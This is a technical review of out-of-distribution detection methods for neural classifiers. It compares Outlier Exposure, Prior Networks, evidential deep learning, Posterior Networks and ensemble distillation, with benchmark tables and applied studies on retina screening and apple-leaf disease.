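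In the second row, even an enormous, varied outlier set from the same source as both CIFAR collections changed the score for CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points. Some classes in the two collections are very similar, such as CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Malinin and Gales were therefore probably too hopeful in expecting a better outlier set to solve the problem. But Outlier Exposure barely changed the score, while the Prior Network fell far below a comparable ensemble, so an unsuitable outlier set seems able to make results worse.

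### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Researchers can no longer repeat the CIFAR experiments with an official copy of the outliers. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) reports that the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset in 2020 after Abeba Birhane, a PhD student in Dublin, found racist and misogynistic labels in it. An automated procedure had gathered the images by searching for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said the dataset was too large, and its images too small, to check by eye. According to Gizmodo Australia, they decided to keep it offline and asked researchers to delete their copies.

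The loss of Tiny Images affects more than replication. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, so a network trained with the rest of the collection as outliers couldn't separate the two groups by source or processing and had to rely more on content. Later studies have used TinyImageNet, OpenImages or other parts of ImageNet as outliers for CIFAR, and these all differ from CIFAR in style as well as subject.

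### Closeness

Training outliers can be close to the in-domain data or to the outliers that the system will later have to detect. The FashionMNIST result shows that being close to the later outliers clearly helps. Such results provide little evidence about unknown outliers, however, and *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that exposure methods can become biased towards the types of outlier they were trained on. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore divides its outlier datasets into two groups and, when testing on one group, takes training outliers only from the other.

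Training outliers don't always have to resemble the ones used in testing. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural images as outliers, and it scored at least 99.8 when tested on icons, textures and photographed letters. Without the outlier training, it had already scored at least 96.4 on these sets, so there was little room for improvement. Results were more mixed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), where training a CIFAR-10 network with an outlier set called TIN-597 improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object but not on MNIST, probably because digits look so unlike natural photographs.

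Using outliers close to the in-domain data should help for a different reason. When the two sources differ superficially, a network can learn to recognise those differences and ignore the rest. In the most direct test, which used text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they preprocessed the outlier sentences to look more like the in-domain ones. They don't give figures for the comparison.

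Closeness to in-domain images in pixel values is not enough to make an outlier useful for training. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to in-domain images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. In another experiment, they gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network. Detection of the hardest test outliers improved, but detection of plain noise became slightly worse. The evidence for training on close outliers is therefore good when the outliers to be detected are also close, and weaker for outliers in general.

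### Variety and size

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety by training CIFAR-10 classifiers using 10, 30 and 50 of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers. The average AUPRs were 78.5, 85.1 and 85.3, with outliers as the positive class; guessing would score about 17. Adding the remaining classes barely changed the result. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 were almost useless as outliers for training a CIFAR-100 classifier.

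They concluded that variety matters as well as size, but each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and they don't mention holding the total fixed, so using fewer classes may also have meant using fewer images. A second result supports their conclusion better. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images, as many as CIFAR-100 has, reduced performance negligibly from the full collection's average AUPR of 90.5. At equal size, Tiny Images therefore appears to have done about 5 points better than CIFAR-100, if both averages cover the same tests.

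This makes variety the better supported of the two, at least for photographs, and suggests that a varied outlier set can be fairly small. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows why that is useful, pointing out that large and varied outlier sets don't exist for some tasks, such as translating from a less widely spoken language.

Uniform noise varies in every pixel, but that variety did not make up for its lack of realism. Images from a generative adversarial network were also a poor substitute, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1 to 89.6. Fine-tuning the same network on Tiny Images then raised it to 97.2. In text, two realistic sources worked about equally well, with scores of 89.3 for Wikipedia articles and 90.1 for books from Project Gutenberg.

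### Overlap with the known classes

Outliers from the web often include the classes that the network should recognise. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using TinyImageNet as an unsorted pool of training images. Their test labels images by content, so a cat from TinyImageNet counts as in-domain for a CIFAR-10 network.

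On this test, plain Outlier Exposure had an average AUROC of 88.9, below the 92.9 of an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The paper's own method, which sorts the pool before using it, scored 97.5. With CIFAR-100 as in-domain data, plain Outlier Exposure scored 78.5 and the sorting method scored 84.5.

The sorting works as follows:

1. Train on the labelled images for 30 passes, then compute an energy score for every image in the pool.
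2. If the network is more confident about an image than about 90 per cent of the labelled ones, add it to the in-domain data with its predicted label.
3. If the network is less confident about an image than about 70 per cent of the labelled ones, use it as an outlier.
4. Discard the rest for now, and sort again after each further pass.

These thresholds are for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, an image counts as an outlier only if the network is less confident about it than it is about 90 per cent of the labelled images.

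The comparison has two weaknesses. Peng and colleagues also added a loss that pulls images of the same class together, so sorting isn't the only difference. They marked only one rival method as re-run, which suggests the figure for plain exposure comes from an earlier paper's networks. The overlap probably made exposure worse than using no outliers, but these weaknesses leave some doubt.

This result is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which replacing a tenth of the outliers with in-domain examples barely lowered the precision, because that calculation assumed examples from the in-domain distribution itself. A TinyImageNet cat belongs to a CIFAR-10 class but differs in style from CIFAR-10's cats, so the network can learn to treat it as an outlier with little effect on how it treats them. Users who care about an image's class and not its source will consider this a mistake.

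*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that training a CIFAR-10 network with TIN-597 as the outlier set also lowered its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images of familiar classes in altered conditions.

### Mining and mixing

Recent methods try to get more from a given outlier set. Mining selects the outliers closest to the boundary of the in-domain data. Mixing combines outliers with in-domain images. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE, a mixing method in which each new image is λx_in + (1 − λ)x_out, a weighted average of an in-domain image and an outlier.

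*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods. It used TinyImageNet as the outlier set for CIFAR-10, and a larger ImageNet collection for ImageNet-1K, the usual thousand-class version. POEM uses outlier mining, and DivOE alters outliers to make them more varied. Mahalanobis++ uses no outliers and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. RecOE, the paper's own method, fits separate low-dimensional spaces to the features of in-domain images and outliers. The table gives average AUROC.

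| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6 | 76.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 95.9 | 88.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 97.5 | 81.6 |
| POEM | 91.0 | 79.4 |
| MixOE | 97.5 | 78.9 |
| DivOE | 97.8 | 82.0 |
| RecOE | 98.7 | 91.1 |

Neither mining nor mixing improved on plain exposure here, and altering the outliers added less than half a point. On ImageNet-1K, a method that used no outliers beat every exposure method in the table except RecOE. These results aren't directly comparable, because the networks trained without outliers started from a different checkpoint and had lower classification accuracy (68.7 per cent, against 75.9 per cent for plain exposure).

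With TinyImageNet as the outliers, plain exposure scored 97.5 on CIFAR-10 in the test by Shen, Fang and colleagues and 88.9 in the test by Peng and colleagues. Both the networks and the tests differed. Shen, Fang and colleagues took all their in-domain test images from CIFAR-10, so recognising that dataset's style would have helped, though not with an image such as a cat from TinyImageNet.

Shen, Fang and colleagues also reported separate results for near outliers, which resemble the ImageNet-1K data, and far ones. Mahalanobis++, which isn't trained on outliers, scored 81.5 on near outliers and 94.8 on far ones. VPC, an earlier method that is trained on outliers, did only slightly better on near outliers, at 82.3, and much worse on far ones, at 87.1. RecOE did much better than Mahalanobis++ on near outliers, at 88.5, and slightly worse on far ones, at 93.6.

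The ranking also depends on the outlier set. With 100 ImageNet classes as in-domain data and 800 others as outliers, plain exposure had an AUROC of 85.8 and RecOE 80.8, although RecOE accepted fewer outliers at the usual threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) raises the same concern about detectors of unexpected objects on roads, where competing methods are trained on different outlier data and little research has examined how that choice affects the results.

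## Experiments with substitutes for outlier data

For many tasks, no available outlier set resembles the inputs the system will later receive. Researchers have tried four substitutes, each of which relies on an assumption in place of the missing data: generating outliers, penalising the network's output on in-domain data alone, fitting a density model to the network's features, and copying the disagreement of an ensemble.

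### Generating points at the edge of the data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, so its images come to resemble the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, changed the generator's loss so that it would produce images at the edge of the data instead. Their generator minimises

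β E_G[ KL( U ‖ p(y|x) ) ] + E_G[ ln(1 − D(x)) ]

where E_G averages over generated images, U gives every class the same probability, p(y|x) is a classifier's output and D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is real. The first term is low where the classifier is unsure, and the second is low where the image looks real. The classifier trains at the same time, on ordinary cross-entropy plus the same first term, so it learns to be unsure about whatever the generator produces.

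The argument for keeping outliers near the edge of the training data came from a classifier of two clusters in the plane. With 100 outliers spread over a square 100 units wide, the classifier was still overconfident near the clusters. With 100 outliers in a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters and had low confidence across the rest of the larger square.

Lee and colleagues set the detector to accept 95 per cent of in-domain images and measured the share of outliers it rejected. Joint training with the GAN raised this share from 14.0 to 39.1 per cent for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on LSUN scenes, and from 46.3 to 98.9 per cent for a house-number classifier. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier with real house numbers as outliers lowered the share to 10.5 per cent, so generated images worked better than unsuitable real ones.

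The researchers still used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate. Their baseline was also weak, because their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled a fifth of the test images.

The generator's loss does not ensure that its images surround the data. The KL term scores each image separately, so a generator that covers only one stretch of the edge does as well on this term as one that covers the whole edge. Lee and colleagues published a figure of generated points tracing the edge of two clusters, but they had first trained the classifier on outliers sampled from a box around the data. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained both networks from scratch. Even after much tuning, their generated points covered only part of the edge, and the researchers expected full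 coverage to be harder in higher dimensions.

They found a second problem when they placed outliers close to the clusters. The classifier was still highly confident at many points farther out, as the theorem on distant inputs suggests. The outliers in the earlier experiment filled a whole square, which may be why that classifier extrapolated better. Adding a separate class for outliers solved the problem in the plane, but a Prior Network has no such class and would need a different output to use this fix.

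Overlapping classes also cause problems for Prior Networks. In a two-class problem, a familiar image that could belong to either class looks real and leaves the classifier unsure, so it satisfies both terms of the generator's loss. If the generator produces such images, a Prior Network trained on them learns a flat Dirichlet instead of one with a sharp peak at the centre. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) instead generates unfamiliar images on which the classifier is confident, which should avoid this problem.

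An autoencoder allows more control over where the outliers go. It compresses an image into a few numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the image from them. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, trained one on MNIST with codes of eight numbers and made outliers in two ways:

- They moved a training image at right angles to every direction in which a small change of its code would move it.
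- They chose codes on the surface of an ellipsoid enclosing 95 per cent of the training codes, and decoded them.

A classifier with an extra class for these outliers scored an AUROC of 99.6 on handwritten letters, compared with 93.0 for the GAN method. Eight dimensions are few enough to surround with samples, but a digit has 784 pixels. That leaves 776 directions at right angles to the data at each image, and each generated outlier covers only one combination of them. The experiments also covered only digits and clothing. *UQGAN* (2022) used a GAN to surround each class separately in photograph datasets. It reported better detection than earlier GAN methods on both CIFAR datasets and TinyImageNet.

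### Generated features and diffusion models

Later methods generate outliers in a network's feature space, which has fewer dimensions than the image. *VOS* (2022) fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and draws outliers from its low-density regions. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) does not assume normality. It finds training examples whose nearest neighbours in feature space are far away, treats them as the edge of the data, and adds random noise to their features to generate outliers.

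*VMF-GOS* (2026) rescales features to lie on a sphere, then draws outliers from a ring around each class's mean direction. The ring starts two standard deviations above the average squared distance from that direction and ends three above it. With 512 features, the paper's formula puts the ring only about 6 to 9 per cent farther from the mean direction than a typical training example.

Methods that generate substitute outliers in feature space can surround the training data with them by design. These methods rely on the network also mapping unfamiliar images outside the region of familiar features. If the network maps an unfamiliar image into the middle of a class, the outliers around that class won't help it recognize the image as unfamiliar.

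Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, can turn altered features back into pictures. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) credits Dream-OOD (2023) with the first use of these models for outlier detection. Dream-OOD perturbs text embeddings, the vectors that guide what the model draws. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the in-domain features closest to a boundary between classes, pushes them across it and decodes them into images. On CIFAR-100, this cut the average share of outliers accepted to about 10.7 per cent, from 40.3 per cent with the best earlier method.

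Looking for outliers near the boundary between two known classes is risky for a Prior Network, because ambiguous images of those classes lie there too. *GOOD* (2025) instead steers a diffusion model towards low-likelihood images and sparse regions of feature space. It acknowledges that the pre-trained model may limit the variety of outliers. That model was itself trained on a collection of images, so the method still depends on outside data, although the user does not have to collect it.

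### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a Dirichlet network that trains on in-domain data alone. Its last layer outputs a non-negative number e_c for each class, called the evidence, and the Dirichlet parameter for that class is α_c = e_c + 1. The paper measures uncertainty as K/α0, the number of classes divided by the precision. When there is no evidence for any class, the Dirichlet is flat and the uncertainty equals 1.

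The loss for one training example is

Σ_c [ (y_c − p_c)² + p_c(1 − p_c)/(α0 + 1) ] + λ KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_c = α_c/α0. The first part is the expected squared error of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. In the penalty, α̃ is the network's output with the correct class's parameter reset to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes counts. The weight λ rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, which gives the network time to learn before the penalty takes full effect.

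For a clear input with three classes, the loss is 0.83 at the flat Dirichlet, 0.0009 at (101, 1, 1) and 0.00001 at (1001, 1, 1), and the penalty is zero at all three. The loss therefore sets no upper limit on precision, whereas a Prior Network is trained towards a target precision.

For an ambiguous input with three equally likely labels, moving from the flat Dirichlet to (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) lowers the squared error by 0.16 but adds a penalty of 4.0 at full weight. The best output is about (1.08, 1.08, 1.08), with a mutual information of 0.25, almost the same as the flat Dirichlet's 0.265. Sensoy and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted the evidence to shrink to zero for examples the network can't classify correctly. But the output then can't be used to tell a familiar input with overlapping classes from an unfamiliar one, a distinction the Prior Network was designed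 to make.

Every term in this loss is an average over training examples, so the output for other inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. Extrapolation can work well. When Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, their network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees, while an ordinary network stayed confident in wrong labels. Presumably, the rotated image no longer activated the features that count as evidence for a digit.

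The same arithmetic can also go wrong. If a ReLU network computes the evidence, then far along a straight line from the origin the precision is

α0 = K + Σ_c max(0, v_c t + a_c)

with t the distance and v_c and a_c constants, as before. If every slope v_c is negative, the Dirichlet becomes exactly flat. A single positive slope makes the precision grow in proportion to distance, and the loss does nothing to prevent that.

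*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended result of the flat prior and the KL penalty. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), however, found that the penalty typically does little to improve uncertainty estimates and pushes the evidence for wrong classes almost to zero, even though real classes share visual features. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) also treats the penalty as optional.

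*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) argues that such penalties may hurt learning, because they push examples towards the region with no evidence. With a ReLU output, an example deep in that region produces no gradient, so the network can't learn from it.

The original paper on evidential deep learning reported much better out-of-distribution detection than Bayesian networks. However, Hofman and colleagues found it among the worst methods in their ImageNet benchmark at detecting textures and wildlife pictures. It was also consistently worse than a single ordinary network at deciding which predictions to withhold.

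Some researchers have put outliers back into training, and Ulmer and colleagues list a 2020 method by Sensoy and others that trains an evidential network on artificial outliers from an autoencoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes a disagreement over where such outliers should lie, in which one method uses only images close to the data and another treats distant ones as equally important.

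### A limited supply of confidence

The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues builds low confidence outside the data into its output formula:

1. An encoder network reduces the input x to a short vector z.
2. For each class, a normalising flow computes the density p(z|c). A flow reshapes a simple distribution through invertible steps, so its density is exact and always integrates to 1.
3. The network multiplies this density by N_c, the number of training examples in the class, and adds 1:

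α_c = 1 + N_c p(z|c)

The amount by which the Dirichlet's concentration parameters exceed 1, summed over the classes and integrated over all z, equals the size of the training set. Raising the density around the training examples therefore lowers it elsewhere, and the Dirichlet is flat where the density is close to zero. The encoder and the flows train together on one of the losses that are nearly equivalent to reverse KL.

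The Posterior Network trained on MNIST had an AUPR of 94.6 on KMNIST and 97.2 on FashionMNIST, about the same as the ensemble. It scored 100 on the unscaled versions of these images, where the ensemble had done badly. With CIFAR-10 as in-domain data and a VGG-16 encoder, it scored 77.7 on SVHN, well above dropout and the Prior Networks trained on noise.

The choice of measure accounts for some of these differences. The 77.7 result used the precision, but the highest class probability gave 80.2, so the density did not improve on the ordinary prediction. With a smaller convolutional encoder, dropout scored 41.7 using the variance of its predictions and 72.9 using the highest class probability, while the Posterior Network scored 72.8 with either measure. Results also varied with the encoder, from 57.7 to 77.7 across the four designs in a separate comparison.

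The ablation on Sensorless Drive gives better evidence for the density model. Removing the flows lowered the score from 88.7 to 31.2, but replacing the Bayesian loss with cross-entropy lowered it only to 82.6. Training the encoder first and fitting the flows afterwards gave a score of 71.8, so the encoder seems to learn more useful features when it trains with the density.

The limit on total confidence is weaker than it sounds because density depends on scale. For example, if a class has 5,000 examples whose codes follow a six-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the count at the centre is about 20. If the encoder shrinks the codes tenfold, that count rises to 20 million, although the total is still 5,000. The precision can therefore rank inputs without being a count of relevant examples. The limit also applies only to codes, not to images, because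 any number of images can share a code.

### One density for all classes

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified the design. An ordinary softmax layer predicts the class probabilities p(c|z), and a single flow supplies the precision. For classification, the output is

α_c = 1 + n(z) p(c|z)

where n(z) is the flow's density times a fixed budget. This has the same form as the ideal Prior Network output, 1 + βw(x)p(c|x). The Prior Network has to learn w(x) by comparing in-domain data with outliers, while the Natural Posterior Network estimates a density from in-domain data alone. The researchers found that scaling the budget with the number of dimensions helped, which is another sign that n(z) is not a literal count.

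They also proved that, in almost every direction, n(z) falls to zero as an input moves away from the origin. The opposite can happen in a Prior Network. The proof requires a ReLU encoder whose outputs are linearly independent in each region and a density with bounded derivatives.

The next table gives the AUPR of networks trained on CIFAR-10, computed from each method's measure of knowledge uncertainty. Random guessing would score about 28 on SVHN. The Prior Network was trained with SVHN images as outliers, so its first score shows only that it learned to detect the outliers it was trained on. The distilled ensemble is a single network trained to reproduce an ensemble's predictions.

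| Method | SVHN | CelebA (faces) | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.1 | 71.0 | 49.7 |
| Ensemble | 82.5 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| Prior Network, SVHN outliers | 99.9 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| Distilled ensemble | 81.8 | 75.9 | 15.8 |
| Posterior Network | 79.2 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 77.8 | 76.9 | 94.9 |

The Prior Network learned almost nothing useful about faces from house numbers, and it did worst of all on faces. The density models' clearest advantage was again on unscaled images, as the theorem predicts. On ordinary images, they were no better than an ensemble at recognising house numbers and only slightly better at recognising faces. Using a single density also hurt performance on Sensorless Drive, where the Natural Posterior Network scored 79.5 and the original Posterior Network scored 92.6.

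Both networks depend on the encoder keeping whatever makes an input unfamiliar. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a shape classifier whose codes contain no information about colour, which would probably miss a change of colour. Two inputs with the same code get the same Dirichlet, however good the density model is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if its code has six, there are 3,066 independent directions in which a small change to the image leaves the code unchanged. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns inputs that move ever farther away in a typical direction.

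Training an encoder to classify does little to make it keep information that doesn't help separate the known classes. This may be part of why the Posterior Network did as badly as evidential deep learning in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, though the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

### Distilling an ensemble

A Prior Network can also learn its Dirichlet from a real ensemble. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, recorded the class probabilities π^(1), …, π^(M) that each of M networks gave for every training input. They then trained a single Prior Network to make those predictions as likely as possible:

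L = −E_x[ (1/M) Σ_m ln Dir( π^(m); α(x) ) ]

Bootstrap Distillation later used this forward-KL loss. The width of the Dirichlet comes from the ensemble's disagreement, so there is no need to choose a target precision. The assumption is that the ensemble disagrees about unfamiliar inputs and that the single network will reproduce this disagreement on inputs it was not trained on.

The second half of that assumption failed in a test on three noisy spirals in the plane. Malinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 100 networks into one network, which mislabelled 12.5 per cent of points, compared with 12.4 per cent for the ensemble and 13.2 per cent for its average member. But the distilled network's knowledge uncertainty was too low in large regions far from the spirals, where it was confident and the ensemble wasn't. This problem went away when they added a thick ring of extra points and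 trained the network to match the ensemble's predictions there.

They repeated the comparison on photographs, with VGG-16 networks and ensembles of 100. The extra inputs came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network and from CIFAR-10 for the other two. The Prior Network used the same images as outliers, with a flat target. The table gives AUROC based on mutual information.

| In-domain data | Test outliers | Ensemble | Distilled | Distilled, extra inputs | Prior Network |
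|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.4 | 92.2 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 88.4 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.7 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 72.7 |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 69.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 59.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |

For the two CIFAR datasets, distillation without extra inputs fell 2 to 5 points short of the ensemble, and adding them recovered 59 to 73 per cent of the shortfall. The extra inputs did not help the TinyImageNet network. The need for them on photographs was therefore moderate, perhaps because the test images were not very far from the training data. On the unscaled images in the previous table, which were a harder test, the distilled network scored 15.8 and the ensemble scored 89.2. The two papers used different ensembles, but the pattern matches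 the gaps around the spirals.

The extra inputs need no labels, and nobody has to decide whether they are in-domain, because the ensemble supplies a target for each one. An unsuitable choice of inputs therefore does much less harm. With CIFAR-10 images added, the distilled CIFAR-100 network improved by about 3 points. The Prior Network, trained to give a flat Dirichlet on the same images, scored 13 points below the distilled network on LSUN. The Prior Network's only perfect score was on CIFAR-100, which has the same source as its training outliers.

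The networks also differed in expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it was 37.9 per cent for the Prior Network and 5.6 per cent for the distilled network with extra inputs. Malinin and colleagues attribute the Prior Network's high error to the flat target, which made the network far too unsure of familiar images that resemble CIFAR-10.

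Distillation doesn't reproduce the ensemble exactly. On test outliers, the distilled CIFAR-10 network was more uncertain than the ensemble it copied. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's predictions there form a shape that no Dirichlet fits, such as several separate clusters. In that case, forward KL would make the network spread its density to cover all of them. Ensemble members' predictions also differ less on training images than on new ones, so the training images understate how much the predictions vary. The single network can at best inherit the ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, and distillation still requires training the whole ensemble once.

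### Many classes

Because the ensemble sets the width of the Dirichlet, distillation avoids a problem that ordinary Prior Networks have with many classes, the shrinking gap between the targets β + K and K. Distillation has a different problem early in training. The derivative for each logit is the same as the one given earlier for forward KL, except that the ensemble's average of ln π_c replaces the target's average.

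Suppose every parameter starts at 1, and the ensemble gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. With ten classes, the derivatives for the nine wrong classes add up to about 5.5 times the derivative for the correct one. With a thousand classes, the ratio is about 230. The first steps of training would therefore mostly fit the tiny probabilities of wrong classes.

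Malinin and colleagues faced a related problem: the ensemble's predictions lie in the corners of the simplex, while an untrained network's Dirichlet lies near the centre. To bring the two closer together, they divided the logits of both by a temperature, which they lowered to 1 during training. They found this essential for photographs. With it, the distilled network mislabelled 37.6 per cent of images in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with 36.6 per cent for the ensemble and 41.8 per cent for a single network.

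### Predicting numbers instead of classes

*Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) extended both kinds of training to tasks with numerical answers. A regression network often predicts a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance. The regression Prior Network outputs a Normal-Wishart distribution over those two quantities, much as a Prior Network for classification outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities.

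With reverse KL, the in-domain target is a weak prior updated by Bayes' rule as if the training answer had occurred β times. For outliers β is zero, so the target is just the prior. This prior can't be completely flat, because a density that is constant over all numbers can't integrate to 1. The researchers therefore built it from the mean and spread of all the training answers, so an outlier gets roughly the prediction one would make without looking at the input.

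Experiments on small tabular datasets compared a Prior Network trained with reverse KL to one distilled from an ensemble. The outliers for reverse KL came from factor analysis with the variance tripled, as they had for MNIST. The distilled network generally detected outliers about as well as the ensemble. The reverse-KL network usually did worse, but it did best on the largest dataset.

The larger test was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. One network was trained on NYU, a dataset of rooms, and another on KITTI, a dataset of roads. Each dataset supplied the training outliers for the other network, and the test outliers were photographs of churches and bedrooms. Reverse KL gave the best detection for the road network but was unreliable for the room network. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the two tasks interfere with each other, since estimating distance depends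 on local detail while telling the datasets apart requires a view of the whole scene. Giving the outliers more weight also involved a trade-off between accuracy and detection.

The distilled network used no outliers, yet it outperformed the ensemble of five it was distilled from on both datasets when the score was knowledge uncertainty. This seems to be a side effect of the poor fit noted earlier, because overstating the ensemble's disagreement on unfamiliar images moves their scores farther from those of familiar images.

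An evidential regression network, also trained without outliers, failed completely on the road data. Its penalty ties high evidence to small errors in distance, and errors tend to be small when objects are close. The churches and bedrooms looked much closer to the camera than the roads did, so the network treated them as familiar.

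## Studies in applied settings

In the depth-estimation experiments, photographs of rooms and roads could serve as each other's outliers. Medical, agricultural, satellite and speech datasets rarely have such a convenient counterpart, and researchers in these fields have mostly used whatever outliers they could get. Their detectors worked best when the test outliers came from the same source as the training outliers.

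### Retina images from other sources

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause irreversible blindness, so screening programmes photograph patients' eyes and refer those with signs of disease. A classifier can make the referral decision, but it becomes less accurate on images from sources it wasn't trained on. It may also confidently recommend referral for a photograph that doesn't show a retina. In *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021) trained two Prior Networks to deal with these problems, using their 2020 loss, which sets corner targets for outliers.

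The in-domain data were 89,413 images from Singapore's national screening programme. The first network decided whether to refer patients and was trained with 25,000 ImageNet photographs as outliers. The second, which only detected unfamiliar images, used the same photographs plus 1,200 retina images from a public Kaggle dataset as outliers. The system discards an image if its mutual information is too high in the first network, and sends it to a human grader if the mutual information is too high only in the second. Otherwise it accepts the first network's decision.

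The table shows the percentage of images flagged by the second network and by an ordinary classifier scored by entropy. The thresholds were set to flag 5 or 10 per cent of the Singapore test images.

| Test images | Ordinary, 5% | Prior Network, 5% | Ordinary, 10% | Prior Network, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (photographs) | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Textures | 1.7 | 97.7 | 2.6 | 97.8 |
| Kaggle (retinas) | 1.2 | 90.9 | 2.2 | 93.5 |
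| Messidor (retinas) | 2.3 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 30.8 |
| Mayuri (retinas) | 6.1 | 21.4 | 10.9 | 34.7 |

The Prior Network flagged nearly all the photographs and most of the Kaggle retinal images as out-of-distribution, but it had trained on images from Kaggle. On the two retinal collections it had not seen, it missed about four-fifths of the images at the lower threshold. A hospital could therefore use 1,200 images from a second hospital to recognise that hospital's images, but should not expect the same performance on images from a third.

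These percentages refer to images from another source, not to wrong referrals. The classifier's AUROC for referrals was 91.0 on Messidor, close to its 92.9 on the Singapore images, so a perfect detector would have sent graders many images that the classifier could handle. Nandy and colleagues also took the thresholds from a test set in which 64 per cent of images needed referral, compared with 6.5 per cent in training. If the network's uncertainty is higher for diseased eyes, its false-alarm rate would differ in ordinary screening.

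Training with the photographs also raised the referral AUROC by 2 to 3 points on all three outside collections. But no other method in the comparison was trained on the same outliers, so the study can't show whether the Dirichlet output contributed anything.

### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared several ways of using one outlier set, but none was a Prior Network. The task was to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, with 8,527 training images. The outlier set contained 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC.

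| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | None | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | None | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-O | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-O | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra "other" class | ImageNet-O | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| WOODS | ImageNet-O mixed with unlabelled leaves | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |

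The simplest method, which treated the outliers as an extra class, was almost perfect. Shah considers it an upper bound and excludes it from the ranking because it requires labelled outliers from the start of training. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also had to know that they were outliers. The methods differed more clearly in their training setup. The network with the extra class started from general ImageNet weights, whereas the others started from the finished apple classifier and trained at a lower learning rate, which may explain some of the gap.

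Training on outliers wasn't always necessary. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs brought a large improvement without it. On flowers, the ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 81, almost as high as Outlier Exposure, when each image was scored by the distance from its features to those of its five nearest training images. The AUROC for the classifier's own score on flowers is less certain, since the paper gives 41.5 in its table and 58 in its text.

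Outlier Exposure also did not converge reliably when trained from scratch. Combining a high learning rate with a heavy outlier weight made the network unsure about apple leaves as well as outliers.

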